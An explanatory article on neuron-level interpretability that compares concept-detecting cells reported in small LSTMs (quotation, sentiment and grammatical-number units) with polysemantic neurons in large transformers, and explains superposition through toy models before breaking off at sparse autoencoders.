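# Why single-neuron interpretations found in small LSTMs have been hard to reproduce in large transformers

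## Neurons in LSTMs and in transformers, and how they are interpreted

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The pieces are usually tokens, which are words or fragments of words, but they can also be single characters. The network turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a neuron is roughly one entry in such a list. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that dates from 1997, processes a text one step at a time and carries a memory forward. It was a standard choice for language modelling until the late 2010s. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can process every position of a text in parallel, and nearly all large language models today are transformers.

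Between 2015 and 2019, several groups reported single neurons in LSTMs that tracked one property a person could name, such as whether the text was inside quotation marks or whether a product review was favourable. Researchers who later examined large transformers mostly found neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated things. The difference may lie in the networks or in how people studied them, and since 2026 researchers have disputed whether it is as large as the field came to believe. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still assume in *NeuronScope* that neurons with several meanings are widespread in large models. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that small sets of ordinary neurons account for some model behaviours just as well as the learned substitutes that many researchers had adopted. Nick Cammarata of the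 AI company Goodfire went further in October 2026. In his preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, read separately) had one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

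### The LSTM

An LSTM keeps two vectors from one step to the next, the cell state c and the hidden state h, both of the same length. At step t it takes in xₜ, a vector that stands for the current character or word, along with the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁. From these it computes four more vectors:

fₜ, iₜ, oₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

gₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Each of the four has its own learned W, U and b. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The update itself is then

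cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate f sets what fraction of each old cell value survives. The vector g holds candidate new values, and the input gate i sets how much of each candidate enters the cell. The output gate o sets how much of each cell shows in h, which is the vector the network predicts from and which also feeds the gates at the next step.

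Suppose one LSTM cell has to record that the text is in French. At the first unmistakably French word, its input gate and candidate value should both be near 1. After that, the forget gate should stay near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the language changes. The forget gate has to be very close to 1 for the cell to keep its value over many steps. At 0.99, the cell retains about 37 per cent of its value after 100 steps, and at 0.999 it retains about 90 per cent.

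Because every product in the update is entry by entry, cell 7 at one step depends directly on cell 7 at the previous step and on no other cell. Other cells can influence it only indirectly, through h and the gates. A single cell can therefore hold one piece of information undisturbed for a long time, and a person can inspect it by plotting its value along a text.

### The transformer block

A transformer has no cell state. At each token position it has a residual stream, a vector that starts as a representation of the token and to which every layer adds something. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the model as a stack of blocks that each perform two such additions. Leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each one, a block computes

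x′ = x + Attention(x and the streams at earlier positions)

n = φ(x′ W_in)

x″ = x′ + n W_out

Attention is the only place where information moves between positions. Each of several attention heads assigns weights that sum to 1 to the current position and all earlier ones. It then multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a learned matrix and takes the weighted sum of the results. The second and third lines are the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time. W_in expands the stream into a wider hidden layer. The nonlinearity φ acts on each hidden value separately; a common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. W_out brings the result back to the width of the stream.

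Each hidden value in the MLP has its own column of W_in and row of W_out. The column is the pattern that turns the value on, and its match with the stream, after φ, gives the activation. The row is a fixed vector that the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the activation. The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions. Llama 3.1 and many other recent models use a gated variant, in which each hidden value is the product of two numbers computed from the stream, only one of which passes through the nonlinearity. The hidden value can then be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, which is a reason to interpret its positive and negative activations separately.

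Nothing in the MLP layer persists from one token to the next. For a neuron to stay on throughout a French passage, the transformer has to compute "this is French" afresh at every token, from the information attention has gathered there. Some neurons do track context in this way. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximated the joint effect of several attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early and small transformer, as a linear summary of the surrounding text, and used it to identify first-layer neurons that depend on interpretable properties of that text. One of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

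### Which numbers count as neurons

Researchers define "neuron" differently. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, call any single dimension of any component's output a neuron. By their definition, the output of one block of the transformer BERT has 768 neurons, which are coordinates of the residual stream, and the output of one attention head has 64. Ferrando and colleagues use the word only for values that come straight out of an elementwise nonlinearity and call everything else a unit or a dimension. Here, a neuron in a transformer is a hidden value of an MLP layer unless otherwise noted. In an LSTM, it is a memory cell or the matching entry of the hidden state.

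The argument for the narrower usage depends on the idea of a privileged basis, a coordinate system in which the architecture encourages features to align with single coordinates. Ferrando and colleagues explain it with a network that has no nonlinearity, f(x) = x W₁ W₂. If the intermediate vector x W₁ is multiplied by any rotation O, and the rotation is undone before W₂, the output is unchanged, since x W₁ O O⁻¹ W₂ = x W₁ W₂. The first coordinate of the intermediate vector is therefore no more special than any other direction. With a ReLU between W₁ and W₂, the choice of coordinates matters. For example, the ReLU turns the intermediate vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). MLP hidden values have a privileged basis for this reason, and so do LSTM cells, because separate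 gates scale separate cells. The residual stream passes through no such function between layers. Arora and colleagues therefore distinguish MLP activations (the hidden values) from MLP outputs (what the layer adds to the stream), and consider only the activations a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes single coordinates more likely to be meaningful, but does not guarantee that they are.

The two designs also differ in how many neurons they have. The LSTM in which OpenAI researchers found a sentiment neuron in 2017 had one layer of 4,096 units. *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* counts 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B, 14,336 in each of 32 blocks, and Llama-3.1-8B has the same dimensions. That is 112 times as many as in the LSTM, and Llama-3-8B is small by current standards. At one minute per neuron and eight hours a day, a person could look at every unit of the LSTM in about nine days,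 but would need about 956 days for the Llama model.

### Giving a neuron a meaning

In a hypothetical example, someone suspects that a neuron, N, detects French. Its activation is near 0 on most text and reaches about 4 on some French text.

The easiest check is to run a large corpus through the model and read the passages where N is most active. *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* provides 32 such passages for each neuron. If all 32 are in French, N's strongest activations may still be a response to something else the passages share. They could all be recipes, or N could respond to accented letters, in which case Portuguese would activate it nearly as strongly. The top passages also omit weaker activations, such as the 1.5 that N might reach on the Latin names of plants, and any French passages on which N stays at 0. Sajjad and colleagues add that the method is subjective and takes too much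 human labour to cover a whole network. Software has since removed much of the labour. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by a language model they had fine-tuned for the task, and reported quality similar to a human expert's on automated metrics.

A stricter test measures how much N's activity overlaps with French text. N counts as on when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. The score is the number of French tokens where N is on, divided by the number of tokens that are French or where N is on, counting each token once. If N is on at 1,000 tokens, 1,000 tokens are French, and 800 are both, the score is 800/1,200, or 0.67. Unlike a list of maxima, this score falls both when N responds to other text and when it misses French, though it still measures only a correlation.

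Probing starts with a concept and looks for neurons that carry information about it. A researcher labels texts as French or not, records the activations of many neurons on them, and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activations. A large weight on N suggests that N carries much of the information, but the size of the weight depends partly on the researcher's settings. Sajjad and colleagues explain that one common penalty on the weights (L1) pushes most of them to zero and picks out a few specialised neurons, while another (L2) spreads the weight over groups. A probe can also memorise its training examples, which researchers check by training it on arbitrary labels and seeing whether it does just as well. Probing can find only concepts for which someone has labelled data. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but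 not that the model uses it, since a network that has just processed French text is bound to contain traces of French in many places.

That requires intervening on N. In ablation, the experimenter replaces N's activation with another value and measures how the output changes. If the model's predictions get worse on French and stay as good on English, N contributes to predicting French. Arora and colleagues set a neuron to its average over a dataset, and also report results with zero, which is simpler but may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. For N the two values hardly differ, but for a neuron whose activation averages 3, zero is itself a strong and unusual signal. In an LSTM, the experimenter has to hold the cell at its replacement value at every step, or the gates will write to it again.

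When ablation changes nothing, the result is ambiguous. N may be unused, or other neurons may carry the same information and compensate for its loss. Ablating groups of neurons would distinguish these cases, but k neurons have 2ᵏ subsets, and Sajjad and colleagues note that finding the right group exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. When ablation does change something, the effect still doesn't establish what N represents. Ablating a neuron that only helped to choose between "le" and "la" would also make French worse and leave English unchanged.

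The last method is to force the value of N, for example by holding it at 4 while the model processes an English prompt and seeing whether the model starts to write French. If it does, a high value of N is enough to push the output toward French in that context. This does not show that N detects French, because in normal use N might respond to the words "translate into French" and stay low in the middle of a French novel. A dramatic result at 40, ten times the highest value N reaches by itself, also reveals little about its ordinary role. Calling N a concept detector requires evidence that its activation tracks French, which the first two methods can supply. Claiming that the model relies on N when it handles French requires ablation, and forcing adds evidence about the direction in which N pushes the output.

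### One concept, several, or a share in many

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model encodes in its activations. For the token "dog", features might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A model may encode a feature in one neuron or across many.

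A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several that look unrelated. N would be monosemantic if it were on only for French. Anthropic (2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Whether concepts look unrelated is a judgement by whoever reads the examples, and someone else may see a connection. Part of the 2026 dispute is about this judgement.

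In a distributed representation, a pattern across many neurons represents a concept, and each of those neurons also helps represent other concepts. For example, neuron A might be on for French and for computer code, and neuron B for French and for sports reports. Both are on for French, but neither is specific to it. Someone who read only the examples that activate A most strongly would find French mixed with code, and ablating A would damage both. A probe with access to both neurons could easily pick out French. These two neurons represent three concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, large networks do the same on a much larger scale, representing more features than they have dimensions, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* presents this as one explanation of why polysemantic neurons exist.

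## Concept detectors reported in LSTMs, and the checks made on them

A person can set an LSTM's weights by hand so that one cell records whether the text is inside quotation marks, but it was less clear that training on ordinary text would produce such weights. To check, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained character-level language models on Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters, and on the source code of the Linux kernel, about 6.2 million. Their LSTMs had one to three layers. The single-layer models had 64 to 512 cells, and the layers of the deeper models were sized to keep the total number of parameters about the same. For each text, they took the LSTM that predicted best, ran it over some passages, and coloured every character by the value of one cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

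Some cells had an obvious function. One started each line at a high value and fell slightly with every character until the line break, so it acted as a counter of line length. Others activated inside quotation marks, inside comments and strings in code, or inside the parentheses after an "if". Another activated more strongly as the code's indentation increased, so it tracked the nesting of blocks.

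The quotation cell is the most persuasive of these because it stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though error signals in training reached back at most 100. Training could therefore never directly reward the network for remembering a quotation mark further back than that. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that the cell had developed on short quotations and then generalised to long ones. That is what one would expect of a stored value, because a cell with its forget gate near 1 and its input gate near 0 keeps nearly the same value from one character to the next, including beyond the 100th.

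Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was above 0.9, and found several forget gates that almost always were. These cells could hold a value for a long time, though a gate at 0.9 still loses a tenth of the value at each step. The networks as a whole clearly used distant text. On *War and Peace* the best recurrent network had a test loss of 1.077, against 1.195 for a model that predicts from counts of what followed the last 20 characters. On the Linux code the losses were 0.84 and 0.889. But this doesn't show that the networks relied on the cells pictured in the paper. Karpathy and colleagues didn't ablate those cells, and they didn't count how often the quotation cell was off inside a quotation or on outside one.

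They also did not say what share of the cells they could read. Karpathy informally estimated about 5 per cent, and added that a large portion of the cells did nothing interpretable and that the hidden state was largely distributed. The best LSTM on the Linux code had two layers and, judging by its parameter count, roughly 600 cells in all, so about 30 would be readable if the estimate held for it. Karpathy gave no criterion or count, so his estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. It still matters for any comparison with transformers, because even the person who found the readable cells could not read most of the others.

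A concept as simple as nesting may not be represented by a single cell either. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for browsing hidden states, includes a test on an artificial language of brackets, nested up to four levels deep, and digits that give the current level. The network was an LSTM with two layers of 300 cells. When the researchers selected a stretch at level four, several hidden states were active across it.

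### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) wanted a representation of text from which a simple classifier could learn sentiment with few labelled examples. They trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews (38 billion bytes) without telling it which reviews were favourable. The model was a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units, a variant that uses the current input to rescale the previous hidden state before passing that state to the gates. One pass through the data took about a month on four GPUs.

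To classify reviews, OpenAI's researchers ran the model to the end of each one, took the final values of all 4,096 cells, and trained a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty, which favours using few units. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's announcement, reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units and that, on closer inspection, a single one was highly predictive of sentiment.

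Radford and colleagues then examined this unit on IMDB, a dataset of full-length film reviews. The unit's final values fell into two clearly separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units. They concluded from this 0.58-point difference that the unit represented almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

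The unit's value also changes character by character within a review, shifting sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous". In one of OpenAI's examples, a reviewer complains that 99.8 per cent of something "got lost in the film". The value drops after "lost" and drops further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment. This is some evidence that the unit does more than react to a list of emotive words.

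In the generation test, Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 or −1 throughout while the model wrote new reviews. Hidden values in an LSTM can approach these limits but not pass them, so the intervention was extreme but not outside the unit's range. The model wrote praise at +1 and mostly complaints at −1, though some of the −1 samples included favourable sentences such as "Great little item." Radford and colleagues thought this might reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed five random samples for each setting and did not report how often the method worked. The samples do show that the unit influences the tone of the output, which Karpathy and colleagues had not shown for any of their cells.

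Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the model had represented sentiment so cleanly. They suggested that sentiment may be very useful for predicting the text of a review, or that the LSTM's gates, which act on each cell separately, may encourage the network to align concepts with single cells. The first explanation would tie the neuron to the training data, which consisted only of product reviews. A model trained on mixed text might be less likely to represent sentiment in a single cell. The model's representation also did poorly on other kinds of text, and was worse than earlier methods on a task that involves judging how similar two image captions are.

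Carvalho reproduced the result in *concept neurons*, a master's project at the University of Freiburg, by training an ordinary LSTM with 2,048 units on about 65 million of the Amazon reviews. One cell again had a much larger classifier weight than the rest. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, this cell alone reached 80 per cent accuracy, against 84.8 per cent for all the cells. Carvalho also looked for parts of speech in an LSTM trained on Wikipedia. He could identify some from one cell but needed two or three for others, so sentiment was an unusually favourable case.

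### Classifying reviews without the sentiment neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much of the sentiment information the unit held. They first retrained the model and again found a sentiment neuron, with the opposite sign, as Nvidia had in its own reproduction. Then they used OpenAI's released weights to train new classifiers on four review datasets, with either all the units, all except the sentiment neuron, or only the sentiment neuron as input. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. MR consists of short film reviews and CR of customer reviews.

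| Inputs to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron never lowered accuracy by as much as one point, and on SST accuracy rose slightly. The bottom row also shows that, of the four datasets, the neuron alone came closest to the full set of units on IMDB, which Radford and colleagues used for their comparison. It was within one point there but at least three points short on the other three. On SST, it made about 39 per cent more errors than the full set.

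Donnelly and Roegiest then trained a classifier on 100 randomly chosen units, and repeated this 1,000 times on SST. Most of the random sets outperformed the sentiment neuron. Only about one set in 41 would include that neuron, so its presence cannot explain the result. But comparing 100 units with one is uneven, because a classifier can combine many weak clues into a strong prediction. When tested individually, a few other units rivalled the sentiment neuron and many were poor predictors. The model therefore represented sentiment strongly in one unit and weakly across many others.

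This shows that the rest of the network also holds the unit's sentiment information, so a classifier doesn't need the unit. The sentiment neuron still qualifies as a concept detector, because its value alone, one of 4,096, classified between 84 and 92 per cent of the reviews correctly, even though nobody had trained the network to recognise sentiment.

Donnelly and Roegiest did not test whether the language model itself needs the sentiment neuron. They deleted the neuron from the classifier's inputs but left the language model intact, so the neuron still fed into the gates of every other cell while the model read each review. The other cells may get some of their sentiment information from it. To find out, one would have to hold the neuron at a neutral value throughout each review, then check whether the remaining cells still carry sentiment and whether the model gets worse at predicting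 the text.

In their last experiment, they added "Wonderful" to the end of every test review and, in a separate run, "Terrible". On SST, accuracy with all units fell from 91.76 per cent to 52.17 with "Wonderful" and to 72.16 with "Terrible". One extra word barely affected accuracy on the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten extra words brought it close to 50 per cent. The added words made little difference when the classifier used each cell's average over the whole review instead of its final value.

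This test used the final values of all 4,096 cells, so it doesn't isolate the sentiment neuron. The result is also consistent with how Radford and colleagues described that neuron, as a running estimate of local sentiment, which should change when the last word is "Terrible". The experiment counts against the stronger claim that the final state stores the overall sentiment of the review.

### Two units for grammatical number

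Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, ablated units inside the language model to study how an LSTM gets verbs to agree with their subjects. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to match "boys", although "car" is closer. Their model, taken from earlier work, predicted whole words and had two layers of 650 units trained on Wikipedia. They generated sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural, and counted an answer as correct when the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

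They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the test. Two units stood out because removing them seriously reduced accuracy, unit 776 only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a dash where ablation reduced accuracy by less than 10 per cent.

| Sentence type | All units | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
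| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Sentences from a natural corpus | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

When a distracting noun intervened, removing one of the model's 1,300 units reduced its accuracy to roughly chance. No other unit consistently had this effect.

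Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the two units operate. When the network reads a singular subject, the input gate of unit 988 opens and its forget gate drops, so the new value replaces the old one. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb is due, so nouns in between don't overwrite the value. Unit 776 does the same for plurals. The weights from each unit to the output have opposite signs for singular and plural verb forms, so the stored value raises the probability of the correct form.

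These gates need a signal that the subject's verb has not yet appeared. To find its source, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict how many phrases were open at each word from the activity of all units, then examined the units with the largest weights. The value of one of these, unit 1150, rises from the subject to the main verb and drops right afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Compared with other units, unit 1150 has exceptionally positive connections to the forget gates of the two number units and exceptionally negative connections to their input gates, so the number units keep their stored values while unit 1150 is high.

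No single ablation hurt performance on simple sentences such as "the boys greet", which suggested that the network also stored number outside units 776 and 988. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units. It worked for several words after the subject, but at the second noun it began to give the wrong answer systematically, because those units now carried the second noun's number. The researchers identified ten of these short-range units. Removing all ten together hurt performance on the simple sentences significantly more than removing ten random units.

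So this LSTM represented the same concept both in specialised units and in distributed form, as the review model did with sentiment. Unlike in the review model, the distributed version could not replace the specialised units when another noun intervened. A dedicated cell can be necessary when a model has to hold one bit of information across distracting material.

Lakretz and colleagues have the strongest evidence of any of these studies. They tested every unit, measured the effect on the model's own predictions, and explained the effect through gates and weights. They also replicated their key findings with other random seeds and settings. But most of their evidence comes from template sentences with a small vocabulary, and removing unit 988 had no large effect on sentences from a natural corpus. The experiments show that units 776 and 988 carry number, but these units may also carry other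 information, because the study didn't examine what they do in text where agreement is not at issue. Apart from unit 1150, the units that helped predict syntactic depth had no easily interpretable behaviour.

### Are selective units important?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave a reason to expect that well-trained networks would depend little on individual units. They trained some image classifiers on correct labels and others on partly or wholly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. They then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and measured accuracy. Accuracy fell sooner in the networks that had memorised shuffled labels. Similarly, among 200 networks with the same design and the same correctly labelled data, the five that did best on new images withstood the loss of units better than the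 five that did worst.

Their explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random loss is more likely to hit something important. This test gives only limited evidence about concept detectors, because a network could depend completely on one neuron for a concept and still look robust. For example, removing 100 of the review model's 4,096 units at random would miss the sentiment neuron about 98% of the time.

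Another of their experiments comes closer to the point. For each unit, Morcos and colleagues compared μ_max, its average activation on the class of images that activated it most, with μ_rest, its average on all the other classes:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

"On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization" scores each unit by how selectively it responds to one class. A unit that averages 4 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.6, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. The paper then reports ablating units one at a time to see whether the selective ones mattered more. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, an effect that came mostly from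 the early layers. The paper warns that methods focused on highly selective units may be misleading, and cites the sentiment neuron among the work that drew attention to such units.

Selectivity alone doesn't show that a unit is important. A few selective units can still matter a great deal, as units 776 and 988 do, even when the correlation between selectivity and importance is near zero. Morcos and colleagues tested no LSTMs, and they measured selectivity for the classes a network had to output rather than for features in general. They said it was unclear whether their results would carry over to features.

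Redundancy further complicates these checks, since other units can make up for the loss of one. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that another group confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units, but that selectivity appeared beneficial when the group removed units cumulatively. The paper also points out that ablating units in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units to learn the task.

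### How the neurons were chosen

Researchers chose to study each neuron described here because it stood out. Karpathy and colleagues picked theirs by eye from networks with several hundred cells, Radford and colleagues followed up one unit among 4,096, and Lakretz and colleagues looked for the largest effects among 1,300 units. Anyone who searches that many cells without a fixed list of concepts will find a few that look meaningful on a few passages.

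Chance does not plausibly explain the sentiment and number findings. Radford and colleagues measured the sentiment neuron's accuracy on held-out test reviews, and several groups found a sentiment neuron again after retraining. Lakretz and colleagues tested every unit in the network, and the number units passed. The quotation and line-length cells have much weaker support. The coloured passages used to illustrate them resemble the lists of strongest examples that researchers later learned to distrust in transformers, although the passages also show the cell's value at every character, including where it is low.

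The sceptics have a stronger case against generalising from these neurons to LSTMs as a whole. The two long-range number units, the ten short-range ones and unit 1150 make up 1 per cent of the network that Lakretz and colleagues studied, and they left most of the other 99 per cent unexplained. Researchers who sample transformer neurons at random are trying to find out what a typical neuron does, which these LSTM studies do not show, apart from Karpathy's rough figure of 5 per cent. An LSTM can have an excellent sentiment neuron and still be mostly uninterpretable, and Karpathy's description of his own networks was close to this.

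## Superposition as the explanation

The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is that a network has more to represent than it has neurons. This explanation is not specific to transformers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its current form and demonstrated it in a small trained network. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Smolensky, who in 1990 defined a superpositional code as one in which the pattern for "A and B" is the sum of the patterns for A and for B. His definition does not specify how many concepts there are. The modern hypothesis adds that they outnumber the dimensions. Without this addition, every concept could have its own neuron.

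### The argument from numbers

The argument has two premises about language and two about geometry. A language model can use a very large number of features, because it predicts text better if it has information about people, places, file formats and minor football clubs. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models even have information about people with a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, and surely more facts than that would help it predict text.

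Most of these features are also rare. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example, presuming that text mentions them much less than once in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for such a feature would be inactive almost all the time.

A space of n dimensions has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but if they only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. Closeness to perpendicular is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Two directions picked at random in 14,336 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.02 of zero.

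Near-perpendicular directions interfere with one another slightly. If two features have a cosine of 0.1, the second appears to be active at 0.1 whenever the first is fully active. The network can remove an error this small with a threshold, but errors add up when many features are active at once. With random directions in 14,336 dimensions, 100 features active at strength 1 produce a typical error of about 0.08 in the reading of any other feature. With 10,000 active, the error is about 0.84, nearly as large as a real signal. Interference therefore stays small only if few features are active at a time, which the rarity of features is supposed to ensure.

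If all four premises hold, a network predicts better when every useful feature has a direction than when each neuron represents one feature and the remaining features are left out. Most of these directions cannot line up with single neurons, so a typical neuron contributes to many features and its activations reflect a mixture of them. The mixtures would likely combine features that almost never occur together, because sharing a neuron then does little harm to the network's predictions. Anthropic's example of a neuron that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests and other unrelated material fits this well.

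Counting features and neurons shows only that some features must share neurons. Most neurons could still represent one feature each, with the remaining features sharing the other neurons. Predicting how a network would distribute features across its neurons requires a model of what training favours.

### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of n feature values, x, into m numbers and then tries to recover the list:

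h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b) = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

Each feature value is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature i, and the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ measures how much feature j affects the reading of feature i.

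Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like a sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term shrinks as the model represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In this linear version, representing more than m features never gives a lower loss than representing m. The ReLU changes this balance by setting negative readings to zero. When only one feature is active, negative leakage into the others adds nothing to the loss, and a negative bias can also cancel small positive leakage.

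Suppose there are five features and two dimensions. The five feature directions have length 1 and point 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon, and every bias is −0.309. The cosine between neighbouring directions is then 0.309, and the cosine between directions 144° apart is −0.809.

If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, its own reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. The reading for each of its two neighbours is 0.309 − 0.309 = 0. The reading for each of the two remaining features is −0.809 − 0.309 = −1.118, which the ReLU turns into 0. The model therefore recovers only feature 1, but at less than full strength. With longer directions, of length 1.20, and a bias of −0.447, it would recover feature 1 at its full value of 1.

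Features 1 and 2 are neighbours. If both are active, the output for each is 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1, so the model recovers them perfectly. Features 1 and 3 are 144° apart, so if both are active, each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU sets to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and isn't active, gets 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309, so it appears in the output instead of the two active features.

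How often features are active together determines whether the pentagon is worth this risk. The table compares the pentagon with two other ways of using the two dimensions, for features that are either 0 or 1, occur independently and matter equally. The first alternative gives two features a dimension each and drops the other three. The second places four features in two opposite pairs, so that the members of a pair cancel if both are active, and drops the fifth. The model always guesses the average value for a dropped feature. The entries are expected squared errors, summed over all five features.

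| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Two features, one dimension each | Four features in opposite pairs | Five features in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The model performs best by ignoring three of the features when features are common, and by representing all five, with occasional mistakes, when they are rare. Elhage and colleagues found the same progression when they trained a model on five features of unequal importance. With no sparsity, the model gave each of the two most important features its own dimension. At 80 per cent sparsity it arranged four features in opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it arranged all five in a pentagon.

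These changes are abrupt. In an even smaller model, with two features and one dimension, the best arrangement jumps between solutions as sparsity and relative importance vary. More frequent features also get more room. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in a trained pentagon more common than the rest, the directions of the other four moved away from it.

### From the bottleneck to MLP neurons

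The two dimensions in this model have no privileged basis, because rotating the pentagon by any angle changes neither WᵀW nor the output. Their closest counterpart in a transformer is the residual stream. The result would apply to MLP neurons only if the hidden values had their own nonlinearity.

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx), and features began to line up with neurons. Many neurons represented a single feature when features were common, and more of them became polysemantic as features became sparser. But the task didn't require this ReLU, since the network still only had to copy its input. When the network had a bias, it learned to make the hidden values positive, so the ReLU had no effect.

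"Toy Models of Superposition" trained networks to compute the absolute value of every feature, a task that requires a nonlinearity. A ReLU network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The networks had 40 neurons for 100 features, so an exact solution would cover only 20 of them. When features were common, each neuron responded to one feature. When features were rare enough, the network approximated the absolute value of more features than it had neurons, and the neurons became polysemantic.

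At intermediate sparsity, neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while some others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and secondary features with small ones. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from the primary feature, and its weaker activations would come from a mixture of features. This resembles what researchers find in language models when they look beyond a neuron's top-activating examples.

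The experiment shows that ordinary training can pack features into shared neurons when the features are rare, mostly independent, and more numerous than the hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues built these conditions into their artificial data, so the experiment doesn't show that language meets them. Under their model, a network should have a mixture of clean and shared neurons, in proportions that depend on how common and how important the features are. They caution that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

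### Sparse autoencoders as evidence

If a real layer holds many sparse features in superposition, it should be possible to recover their directions. The method that became standard is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a vector of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

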